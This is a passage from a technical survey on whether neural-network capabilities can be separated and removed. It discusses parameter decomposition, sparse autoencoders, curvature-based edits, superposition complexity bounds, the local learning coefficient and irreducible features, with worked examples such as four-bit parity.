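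The experimenters should compare the sizes of the class circuits, counted in nodes, at matched fidelity. They should also delete the nodes most specific to each class and measure how much the other classes suffer. If Zhang is right, only the last model should have smaller and more separable circuits. If long recovery produces them too, sparsity can reorganise a network at any stage, given enough training. A fifth model could start from random weights but keep the pruned model's pattern of connections, to test whether that pattern itself hinders separation.

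The same question about timing applies to gradient routing. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to add-on modules for pretrained models of up to 32 billion weights. The original weights stay frozen, so this can isolate what a model learns during fine-tuning but can't reorganize the capabilities it already has.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to separate hazardous knowledge from general knowledge in mixture-of-experts models that are already pretrained. A chosen set of experts trains only on hazardous text. The other experts train only on general text, with the chosen set switched off. The routers train on both, and everything else stays frozen. Hazardous knowledge in the general experts should fade because nothing in their training maintains it. If a model treated this way relearned the hazardous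 material as slowly as one that had never seen it, separation could begin after pretraining.

### How much entanglement the task itself requires

The digit and memory experiments are the clearest evidence that training can cause entanglement. In each, networks could do the same task with two functions mixed together or kept apart, depending on how they were trained. So if we can't remove one capability from an ordinary network without damaging others, we can't conclude that its capabilities are inseparable in principle. But separating capabilities during training doesn't make them any easier to separate in existing models.

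Some of the damage would remain however the weights were arranged. When Shilov and colleagues left biology articles out of the training data, the model got worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, even though the saved computation was used to train it on other articles. No weights were removed, so the model got worse because it missed things biology articles teach that help with those subjects. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing may reduce the harm.

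A model trained without the unwanted data is therefore a better baseline for judging pruning than the original model. If deleting the biology weights harms chemistry more than leaving the biology articles out of training would have, the extra harm comes from how the network arranged its knowledge, and a different training method might avoid it.

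## How the answer changes with the choice of components

A different training method is no help with a network that already exists, but a different way of dividing its weights may be. In the two-neuron network, the matrix that turns the inputs a and b into the activations a + b and a − b has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). We can write it as the sum of two simpler matrices in more than one way:

| Division | First piece | Second piece |
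|---|---|---|
| by neuron | rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) | rows (0, 0) and (1, −1) |
| by input | rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) | rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) |

Both pairs of pieces add up to the same weights. If the weights are divided by neuron, removing the second piece deletes the second neuron, which damages both outputs. If they are divided by input, removing the second piece stops the network from outputting b but leaves a intact.

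Each piece in the table is a rank-one matrix, which measures its input along one direction and adds that amount of one fixed pattern to its output. For example, the first piece of the division by input adds a to both neurons. Every weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, so researchers need some way to choose among them.

### Four demands on the pieces

Parameter decomposition makes this choice by optimization. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for pieces that meet four demands:

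- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- On that input, ablating the others wholly or partly, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is simple, with as little computational machinery as possible.

Both divisions in the table meet the first demand, and their pieces are equally simple. Which division better meets the second demand depends on the inputs, so the best pieces depend on the data as well as the weights. If only one of a and b is nonzero on most inputs, the division by input needs one piece on those inputs and the division by neuron needs both. If a and b are always equal or opposite, one of the neurons is always at zero, so the division by neuron needs one piece and the division by input needs two.

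The third demand rules out a decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues imagine, with a separate piece for every training example. Each piece gives the right output on its own example and counts as unnecessary on all the others, and one last piece makes the total correct. Every example then needs only one piece, but the decomposition is a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails when some of the supposedly unnecessary pieces stay on, because they interfere with the output.

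Without the fourth demand, the whole network could count as a single piece. Bushnaq and colleagues allow only rank-one pieces and penalise pieces that the network needs for many inputs, but a rank-one piece needed for few inputs may still have more than one function. Some of their pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed along the piece's direction and the other when they pointed the opposite way.

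### From attribution to adversarial ablation

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the method. The method used gradients to estimate each piece's attribution, which is how much it contributed to the output on a given input. It then switched off all but the pieces with the highest attributions and trained the rest to reproduce the output. In three toy networks with known mechanisms, it recovered those mechanisms with small errors, even when one spanned several layers. But every piece took as much memory as the whole network, and gradients only approximate the effect of removing a piece.

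A successor later in 2025 used the cheaper rank-one pieces and replaced attribution with random ablation. Its training repeats three steps:

1. A separate network estimates how important each piece is on the current input, from 0 to 1.
2. The program multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount.
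3. The program compares the output with the original network's. It then adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates to reduce the difference, with a penalty for high importance.

Random ablation can miss damaging combinations. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant pieces each shift an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Removing all of them changes nothing, and multiplying them by random numbers between 0 and 1 typically shifts the output by only about 0.3, but removing just the 50 that push it down shifts it by 5. The 2026 version therefore adds an adversary, which searches for the most damaging multipliers within the permitted ranges.

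### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a language model with 67 million weights and four layers. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, and divided the other 24 matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of these pieces ended up in use, and processing a token requires 205 of them on average.

Keeping only the pieces needed for each token raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had already reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also withstands only a weak adversary. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence between the output probabilities and the original model's was 0.83 (it is 0 for identical probabilities). After 320 steps it was 40.2. Removing some sets of pieces together therefore changes the output greatly, even though the importance network rates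 those pieces as unimportant.

The figure of 205 pieces is a count per token, like Goodfire's pruning figures for neurons, not the number a capability needs. The number of pieces needed for a single prediction depends heavily on the kind of ablation. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With an ordinary learned mask, Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that raised this to 0.895, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary controlled the other pieces. When they included the adversary in the search, they needed 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was still only 0.443.

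Of those 150 pieces, 95 also appeared in the 160-piece circuit for "his" after "The prince lost". The pieces that carry the femaleness of "princess" forward to the next token were not shared. A cut might therefore remove one prediction and spare the other, but it would have to avoid the 95 shared pieces.

The clearest difference from older decompositions is in the attention layers. In an attention head, the current token has a query and each earlier token has a key, and the head takes most of its information from tokens whose keys match the query. One head in the model's second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers who divide the network by heads would call it a previous-token head. But several other heads in that layer also attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all of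 them. This ablation is much better evidence that the heads share this behaviour than the piece having weights in several heads, because the method allows every piece to span them all.

That query piece also works with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation and line breaks, to make heads attend to the last boundary in the text. If the components are heads, deleting the previous-token head removes part of both behaviours. Deleting the shared query piece should also damage both. Deleting only the key piece for boundaries might remove attention to boundaries but leave attention to recent tokens, which depends mainly on a different key piece. So even within one layer, whether the two behaviours appear entangled could depend on which matrix an engineer deletes.

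Bushnaq and colleagues also edited by hand a piece of the model that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the pattern it adds so that the model would tend to complete every emoticon as the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, with limited effects on other text. They compared it with LoRA, which trains a small addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples did less damage than the edit to nearby tokens but more to text in general, and one trained on 947 examples did less damage to both. They say they chose this example because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The edit adds a strong new signal to one of six such pieces in that matrix, so it does not show that removing the piece would remove the ability to predict emoticons.

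The method of Bushnaq and colleagues relies on an assumption about the question at issue: that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Otherwise the network would have no distinct parts and could not be decomposed. The optimizer will favour sparse pieces whether or not the assumption is true. The assumption is still partly testable, since a network without distinct parts should be hard to reproduce from a few pieces at a time. The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 and the weakness against a determined adversary are therefore more informative than the existence of the pieces. Better optimization might reduce both problems, and the researchers expect that it can.

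They are also cautious because the model is small, they have no general measure of a piece's simplicity, and their diagrams show how strongly pieces influence one another on a particular prompt but not the full calculation. They still hope to build up from explanations of single inputs to an account of a whole network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from that ambition in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Anthropic's did so in December 2026, in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, to concentrate on safety work that could produce results sooner. These decisions are evidence that complete decomposition is difficult and slow to produce useful results, but they don't imply that networks have no separable parts.

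### When the parts change from run to run

If a decomposition finds a network's own parts, repeating it with other settings should give much the same result. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this for their pieces and for transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, using a few features from a long list.

For a given number of active parts, the pieces raised the loss less than transcoders did, under three ways of counting parts. But the transcoders were trained to match each block's output, while the pieces were trained to match the model's final predictions. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, the pieces' advantage disappeared. One of these transcoder models raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the pieces.

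The transcoders were much more fragile, however. The researchers had trained some on activations from the original model and others on activations that already contained errors from transcoders in earlier layers. When they swapped these conditions, the rise in loss reached about 3 for the first group and about 2 for the second. For the pieces, the rise stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, so a good score did not mean that each had copied its own block.

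Longer lists also divide features more finely. When transcoders had room for 32,000 features instead of 4,000, the number in use grew roughly in proportion. In one comparison, 57% of the features on the shorter list had at least two close matches on the longer one, which suggests that single features had split. The number of pieces in use, by contrast, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when the method had eight times as much room, and only 2.7% of the pieces from the smallest run had two or more matches in the largest. The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because a piece with no close match also counts as unsplit.

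Such failures to match seem to be common. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method from several random starting points and measured the similarity between each part and its closest counterpart in another run, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. Similarity averaged about 0.5 for the directions that pieces read from or write to, and 0.28 for whole pieces. With their usual training, standard transcoders scored 0.81 and a kind that writes to several layers at once scored 0.61. When trained on final predictions, they scored 0.44 and 0.35, respectively. The pieces from different runs are far more alike than random ones, which scored 0.01, but they are not a fixed set of the network's parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

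Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with lists of about 131,000 features on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B. Lists from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. Longer lists also split features, as they do in transcoders. So two researchers studying the same capability in the same network could disagree about how many and which features it uses, only because they chose different settings.

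*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result. Sparse autoencoders were trained on the activations of transformers with random weights, and in an automated test their features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained transformers. Even random layers preserve some of the structure of the text they receive, such as which token is present, which helps explain the result. A list of features with clear labels is therefore weak evidence about what training put into the network.

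### Directions ordered by curvature

The methods above learn their components. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) instead calculates a set of directions in the network's weights and ranks them by how much the network depends on them. It measures this by the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction. The loss on a memorised passage tends to have high curvature, because small changes to the weights involved spoil the recitation. But each passage depends on different directions, so when the loss is averaged over many texts, it is nearly flat along these directions and stays curved along those that many texts use. Removing the flattest directions should therefore damage memorised passages first.

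The full calculation is impossible for a large model, so they used an approximation with three steps:

1. Find the main directions in the activations that enter a weight matrix, and the average squared activation along each.
2. Find the main directions in the gradients at its output, and the average squared gradient along each.
3. Pair every input direction with every output direction. Each pair defines a rank-one piece, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two averages.

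If two input directions have averages of 4 and 1, and two output directions have averages of 9 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first pair has 72% of the total curvature, so someone who wanted to keep at least 60% could remove the other three.

Merullo and colleagues made this kind of cut in two weight matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They kept 60% of the curvature. The table shows how much of the original score the edited model kept on each kind of task.

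| Task | Score kept |
|---|---|
| logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| questions with the source text supplied ("open-book") | 93–99% |
| recalling facts without a source ("closed-book") | 74–86% |
| mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but changed by only a few points on countries' largest cities. This fits the idea that a rare fact depends on directions the model uses for few other texts.

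Logical reasoning and recitation therefore come close to passing one half of the separability test. The other half would require a cut that ruins reasoning and spares recitation, which the experiment did not aim to find. Arithmetic is less clear, because a score of about 70% is far from ruined. It may also be especially sensitive to general damage, since one wrong digit spoils an answer. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why some tasks suffer more. The flat directions might store memorised sums, or a precise method of calculation that little else in the text requires.

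The separation does not depend entirely on curvature. A comparison edit used singular value decomposition, which divides a matrix into rank-one pieces ranked by size and needs no data. The original model could recite almost all of the test passages. After the curvature edit, it recited 3.4% of passages from the training collection and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. After the comparison edit, it recited 3.0% and 17.5%, and predicted ordinary text slightly better than after the curvature edit. In a smaller model, however, the comparison edit left 39.6% of the quotations intact, compared with 27.7% for the curvature edit. Both edits suppressed quotations better than a mask over individual weights that was trained to forget particular passages. In the larger model, that mask left 6% of the training-collection passages and 60% of the quotations intact.

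Judged only on passages from the training collection, all three divisions separate recitation from other abilities about equally well. The quotations show that the mask mostly removed particular passages, while the other two edits damaged recitation more broadly. Merullo and colleagues do not claim the memories are gone for good, and they expect further training could bring some back.

### Pieces with few connections

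Rank-one pieces can be simple in one sense, but each may still read from every input and write to every output. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits these connections directly by approximating a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. A row of new units sits between the two matrices, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A solver adjusts the two matrices in turn so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as the original matrix on sample text, while keeping the number of nonzero weights within a set limit.

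The fit needs very little text. For one matrix of GPT-2 Small, 16,384 tokens were enough, while transcoders needed about two million to reach similar accuracy. A version that uses no text and only approximates the weights also gave usable units, but it predicted text less well when the budget was tight.

To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task, then tested whether the top-ranked units were sufficient and necessary for it. In the main comparisons, before searching for circuits, they checked that the model predicted ordinary text equally well with each replacement for a matrix, to within 0.001 of loss. The sparse units gave circuits with fewer connections than transcoders did on all four tasks in GPT-2 Small. They also did so on three tasks in Qwen3.5-27B, but there the researchers replaced only one matrix, and two of the comparison methods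 fell slightly outside the 0.001 limit.

Some of this advantage comes from counting connections rather than units. On a year-completion task like the one Faumi and Sumanathilaka used, a circuit of sparse units in GPT-2 Small needed 12,303 connections to keep its full performance. A transcoder circuit needed 184,320, about 15 times as many. (This comparison used a tighter budget, which made text prediction slightly worse.) Each transcoder feature had 3,840 connections, so that circuit contained only 48 features. The sparse units averaged 768 connections each, so their circuit contained about 16 units. The 15-fold difference therefore combines a factor of five from how the units are built with a factor of about three from needing fewer of them.

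Yan and colleagues tested this point with two exact decompositions of the same GPT-2 matrix, one from singular value decomposition and one from random directions at right angles to one another. Both have dense connections, and both needed more connections than the sparse decomposition. The sparse decomposition also needed fewer units in most cases. But the dense decompositions needed about as few units on a task that requires naming the person who received something, and for small effects on a task that requires completing the documentation of Python functions. If random directions can give a circuit with as few units as a carefully fitted decomposition, a small number of units is poor evidence that those units are natural parts of the network.

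When the researchers replaced a whole MLP block instead of one matrix, the results were more mixed, and transcoders sometimes needed fewer units. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once. The errors accumulated and the loss rose to 3.90, but fine-tuning the nonzero weights brought it down to 3.44. The loss was 3.45 for a model that was sparse during training and had the same shape and almost the same number of nonzero weights. On two of the four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally large. On the other two, removing the circuits from the modified GPT-2 Small had the expected effect, but removing them from the model that was sparse during training did little harm or even helped.

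This is some evidence that small circuits don't require sparsity from the start of training, though Zhang's work on pruned image models suggested they might. The evidence is limited because the sparsely trained model was only partway through its schedule, and the search in that model could choose only among MLP neurons. Fine-tuning also changed the first model's weights, so its circuits don't simply describe the original GPT-2. Yan and colleagues describe their circuits as local and not unique. They measured each circuit only on its own task, so the results don't test separability.

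### Whether a flexible method can always find parts

A sceptic could object that a method with enough freedom will find separate parts in any network. This is correct in the extreme case where the method may use any pieces that add up to the original network. Two capabilities would then be separable whenever a network of the same shape could have either one alone. Suppose a network can do A and B, and a different set of weights for it can do only A. Further training can often produce such weights. Take the A-only weights as the first piece, and the original weights minus the A-only weights as the second. The two pieces add up to the original network, and removing the second leaves A without B.

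The other demands prevent this trick from always working. Partly removing the second piece gives a network on the straight line between the two sets of weights, and for the trick to work, every network on that line would have to do A. The difference between the two sets may also be far too complicated to count as one simple piece. How much we can learn about entanglement from a decomposition therefore depends on how strictly it enforces these demands. The results with stronger adversaries are a reason to doubt that the current method enforces the third demand strictly enough.

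Choosing the pieces afresh for each input also allows too much freedom. A program could recognise French and switch off the whole network whenever French appeared, leaving Python untouched. This would only put a filter in front of the network, so it would not show how the network stores French. A test of separability should therefore fix the set of pieces to remove before measuring either capability, as the curvature edit did.

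The freedom to choose components weakens some results more than others. As with masks, if a fixed cut ruins one capability and spares another on new inputs, it still separates them, even if the researchers searched thousands of decompositions to find it. This freedom is a stronger objection to claims that the network is built from those particular components, or that a capability needs a certain number of them, because the components and their number can change with the random seed, the length of the component list or the way of counting.

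The random-weights control for masks could also measure how much of the apparent structure comes from the decomposition method itself. Researchers would run the method on a trained network, a random network, and the trained network with its weights shuffled within each matrix, using the same limit on pieces and the same adversary. If the trained network were no easier to reproduce from a few pieces per input than the other two, training would have contributed little to its apparent parts.

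## What would count as an irreducible core

Part of a function's cost may remain however researchers divide the network and however they compress it. That remainder would be the function's irreducible core. When an experiment fails to make a function smaller, it is tempting to say that it has reached such a core, but this could mean any of three things:

- No smaller subset of these components performs the function.
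- No smaller network of any kind performs it.
- The function has no parts.

A core could be irreducible in three senses. The first is that no smaller subset of the trained network works, which depends on the particular network and how it is divided. The two-neuron network, for example, needs both neurons to output *a*, but retraining can reduce this to one. The second is that no smaller network can compute the same function, which tests on one trained network can't settle. The third is that the function can't be broken into simpler parts. This doesn't follow from the second, because a function can need a large network and still consist of many simple steps.

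### Four-bit parity and the choice of parts

Four-bit parity is small enough to check all three claims. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, XOR becomes multiplication, and the parity of x1, x2, x3 and x4 is their product. As with longer parities, knowing all but one of the bits doesn't help predict the parity. The parity is also uncorrelated with the product of any smaller group of the bits. For example, multiplying it by x1x2 leaves x3x4, which averages zero. Parity is therefore indivisible if the only parts we allow are smaller groups of bits.

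Three XOR gates in a chain can compute the product x1x2x3x4. The first multiplies x1 by x2, the second multiplies the result by x3, and the third multiplies that by x4. All three gates are necessary, since fixing any gate's output at a constant makes the final answer no better than a guess. No smaller circuit of two-input gates works either, because each gate merges two signals into one, and getting from four signals to one takes at least three merges. But the function clearly has parts, and they aren't unique, since three XOR gates can compute the product in 15 different arrangements, with different intermediate results.

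The minimum of three depends on which gates we allow. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define a circuit relative to a basis, the set of permitted gates. If the basis includes a four-input parity gate, one gate is enough. If it has only AND, OR and NOT, the obvious way to build each XOR takes four gates, so the chain takes 12. The gap widens with longer lists. Complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that computing parity with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates takes a number of gates that grows faster than any power of the list's length.

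Neurons divide the function differently again. Let s be the number of 1s among the four bits. One layer of four ReLU neurons can compute

parity = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3),

which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 as s goes from 0 to 4. No neuron here computes the XOR of a pair. The last neuron matters only when all four bits are 1, so deleting it leaves the network right on 15 of the 16 inputs. Deleting any gate from the chain leaves it no better than guessing. The two networks compute the same function, so how badly a cut damages a network can't be a property of the function alone.

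The same applies to reading features back from a network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two sparse features that share one dimension. As in the pentagon, a ReLU readout works well when the features are rare, but every linear readout misses at least half the variance of each feature. An experimenter who allowed only linear readouts could conclude that the two features were hard to tell apart.

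### Description length

Gates and neurons are different units, so comparing three gates with four neurons means little. Bits provide a common unit. The minimum description length principle measures a model by the total number of bits needed to send the model and then the data encoded using the model.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a list of 1,000 random four-bit inputs, and the receiver needs their parities. Sending the answers directly takes 1,000 bits. Sending a table with the parity of each of the 16 possible inputs takes only 16 bits, and the receiver can then look up every answer. A table that ignores the fourth bit takes 8 bits, but its predictions are no better than guesses, so the sender still has to send 1,000 bits of answers, for a total of 1,008.

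If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, sending that answer takes about log2(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. A language model's loss is an average of these lengths, so description length measures both a network's size and its errors in bits.

The 16 bits also depend on both sides agreeing that the message will be a table. If they had agreed instead on a short list of common functions that included parity, a few bits would be enough. Kolmogorov complexity removes much of this arbitrariness by measuring data by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a large model but could easily exceed the number of bits needed to describe four-bit parity.

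No procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short description proves that the complexity is low, but failing to find one proves very little. An ordinary file compressor needs about 415,000 bytes for the first million decimal digits of π because it can't detect a pattern in them, yet a program of a few hundred characters can print them all. Every compression result is therefore an upper bound. If a pruned network predicts Python well with 100 million weights of 16 bits each, then predicting Python that well takes at most 1.6 billion bits, and a better method could lower this figure.

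Goldberg and colleagues explain that finding the shortest program is possible in principle when we consider only programs that finish within a time limit, but no efficient method can do it in every case if a basic kind of secure cryptography exists. A related problem, the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, is to decide whether any circuit with at most a given number of gates computes a given function. Its input is the function's complete table of answers, which has 16 entries for four-bit parity but more than 10^30 for a function of 100 bits. For a language model, the table would be too large to write down.

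### Lower bounds for many features at once

Showing that the number of bits needed can't go any lower requires a proof, and the simplest proofs rely on counting. B bits have 2^B possible settings, so an architecture whose weights take B bits can compute at most 2^B different functions. If a family contains more than 2^B functions, the architecture can't compute them all.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) applies this argument to networks that compute many features at once. In one of its main problems, the network receives m yes-or-no features and must return them in a specified new order. Four features have 24 possible orders, and since 4 bits can distinguish only 16 of them, the weights need at least 5 bits. A million features need about 18.5 million bits. In the other main problem, each of the m outputs is the AND of a specified pair of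 inputs.

For both problems, the weights need on the order of m log m bits, or on the order of m log m parameters if each has a fixed number of bits. Adler and Shavit use this to derive a lower limit on neurons. A network with a fixed number of layers, each an n-by-n matrix of weights, has on the order of n² parameters, so n must be at least on the order of √(m log m). They also construct networks that come close to this limit, with about √m × log m neurons. Storing m features in superposition, without computing them, can take as few as log m neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would take about 20 neurons to store and at least about 4,500 to compute.

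We can use these formulas to estimate how much smaller a specialised network could be. Suppose a network computes 1,000,000 features, and the capability we want to keep needs 10,000 of them. Then m log m (using base-10 logarithms) falls from 6,000,000 to 40,000, so the parameter bound falls by a factor of 150. The neuron bound falls by a factor of about 12, the square root of 150. These ratios ignore constants, but they suggest that keeping 1% of the features could take about 8% of the neurons.

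Pruning might also stall because small networks need more neurons per feature than large ones. Large networks have more connections per neuron, so each neuron can help to compute more features. By the same formulas, 100 separate networks with 10,000 features each would need about eight times as many neurons in total as the single large one. They would need only about two-thirds as many parameters, because they would not have to specify connections between groups. If the original network were close to the limit, a capability with 10,000 features might therefore need about 8% as many neurons even in a network that did nothing else. An engineer who pruned the original to that size and could remove nothing more might mistakenly blame entanglement.

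The bounds hold for any architecture and activation function, even if no more than two input features are ever present at once, and even if the network gets a fixed share of inputs (less than half) wrong. They are weaker when the outputs may come in any order. For pairwise ANDs with errors allowed, the bound then drops to the order of m bits. The problems are also much simpler than language, with yes-or-no features and exact rules.

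These limits are compatible with the result of Hänni and colleagues that a layer can compute every pairwise AND with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log m. That layer has a separate input for each feature and a separate readout for each pair. Most of its weights are in those connections, so the neuron bound doesn't apply, although the parameter bound still does. The comparison is closer when the inputs are also in superposition. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the construction by Hänni and colleagues lets a network of width d imitate a circuit of width about d^1.5. Adler and Shavit's construction gets close to d² because it removes small errors with a threshold after every stage.

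The bounds apply to a family of functions and not to any particular one, which is their most important limitation for compression. Almost all orderings of a million features take about 18.5 million bits to describe, but the one that leaves every feature where it was takes only a few words. Adler and Shavit say their result limits how far a model can be pruned or distilled while keeping its expressibility, the range of functions it could compute with other weights. An engineer who compresses a trained model usually wants to keep only the function it computes now. That function may have a short description, since training data have regularities that a random ordering lacks.

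### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can try to estimate how much precision a given trained network's weights need. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the right answer is six times the input. Weights of 2 and 3 are correct, but so is any other pair with a product of 6, such as 1 and 6. The correct settings form a curve, and moving along it doesn't change the loss. If the two weights instead had independent functions that required exactly 2 and exactly 3, only one setting would be correct.

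The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this difference. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings that raise the loss by at most ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. With independent jobs, the squared error grows with the square of the distance from the correct setting, so the acceptable settings fill a patch whose width and height are both proportional to √ε. Its area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. With the curve, the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε and whose length hardly changes, so λ is 1/2. In general, a network with d weights and no redundancy has a λ of d/2, and redundancy lowers it.

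*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to description length. Halving the permitted error adds about λ bits to the description of an adequate setting. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, some two-part code for n pieces of data is about λ log n longer than the code a sender and receiver could use if they already knew the true probabilities.

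They then tested the connection on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. For each copy, they rounded the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Copies with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding. The relationship was close to linear over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 for the copies included in the fits.

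This is less impressive than it sounds, because both quantities generally rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that plotting the required precision against the training step gives curves of a similar shape. A stronger test would compare copies with the same amount of training but different values of λ.

The relationship was close only for rounding, and was weaker for kinds of compression that are closer to removing parts. When the researchers dropped the smallest rank-one pieces of selected weight matrices, models with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. They also deleted attention heads at random and retrained the rest for 1,000 steps, but several of the resulting loss curves were so uneven that the researchers did not compare them with λ.

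The estimates are uncertain. Urdshals and colleagues obtained values of λ in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights, and they describe these values as unrealistic. The values also change with the settings of the sampling method. For these reasons, they compare only copies of the same model. Exact values are hard to derive even for much simpler networks, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds.

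Even an exact λ would describe only the neighbourhood of one solution. A different setting of the weights could have the same loss and a lower λ, and a different architecture could be simpler still. λ also measures total complexity without identifying any parts. It could still be useful for studying capabilities, because researchers can compute the loss on any set of inputs they choose. Urdshals and colleagues hope that this line of work will eventually establish limits on how far specific capabilities can be compressed.

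### Features that no rotation can split

The claim that something has no parts needs a list of permitted ways to split it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, provide one for features. They allow a feature to take up several dimensions, and call it reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

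- a and b are statistically independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other;
- the feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and in one of those cases b is constant.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or a mixture of parts that don't occur together. Latitude and longitude could form a reducible feature with independent parts. The breed of a dog could form a mixture, since a dog mentioned as a poodle isn't also a beagle. The two-neuron network's activations are reducible too, because a rotation recovers the independent values a and b.

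In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent however we turn the axes, because knowing how far the point is to the right leaves at most two possible heights. A straight line can pass through at most two of the seven days, so there is no direction along which most of the days have the same coordinate.

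Real features rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the strict definition with two scores. These are the smallest amount of information that a and b share under any rotation, and the largest fraction of points that fit inside a narrow band. They grouped similar directions from a sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters and ordered the clusters by the two scores combined. The circles they had already noticed in GPT-2 for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

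To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the starting day to another point on the circle and set the rest of that token's activations to their averages. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing all of them with those for the other day, which is good evidence that the model calculates with the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so a feature can be present without supporting the capability we might expect.

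An irreducible feature isn't necessarily entangled with anything. The circle representing the days of the week needs only two dimensions, and an engineer might remove it as a unit without harming other features. It is also irreducible only under rotations and shifts, since a nonlinear step could replace its two coordinates with a single number from 0 to 6. Whether it meets the definition also depends on the text. If the text mentioned only Mondays and Thursdays, the days would form two points on a line.

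Engels and colleagues point out that their definition is statistical and doesn't involve interventions. It describes how a feature's values are distributed, while the question for compression is whether a computation can lose one part and keep another. They also found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

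### Cores that recur

If repeated searches return the same components, those components are less likely to be an accident of one search. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked for such components in BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They froze the weights, learned masks over attention heads and whole MLP layers, and replaced deleted components with their average outputs. They ran the search from 12 random starting points at each of two deletion levels, 50% and 70% of the components.

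Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in every one of these subnetworks. If the sparser searches had chosen heads at random, we would expect fewer than one head in ten thousand to appear in all 12. Four of the nine mainly attend to words that both sentences share. This suggests a shortcut, because sentences that share many words often follow from one another in the training data. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore call the nine heads the heuristic core.

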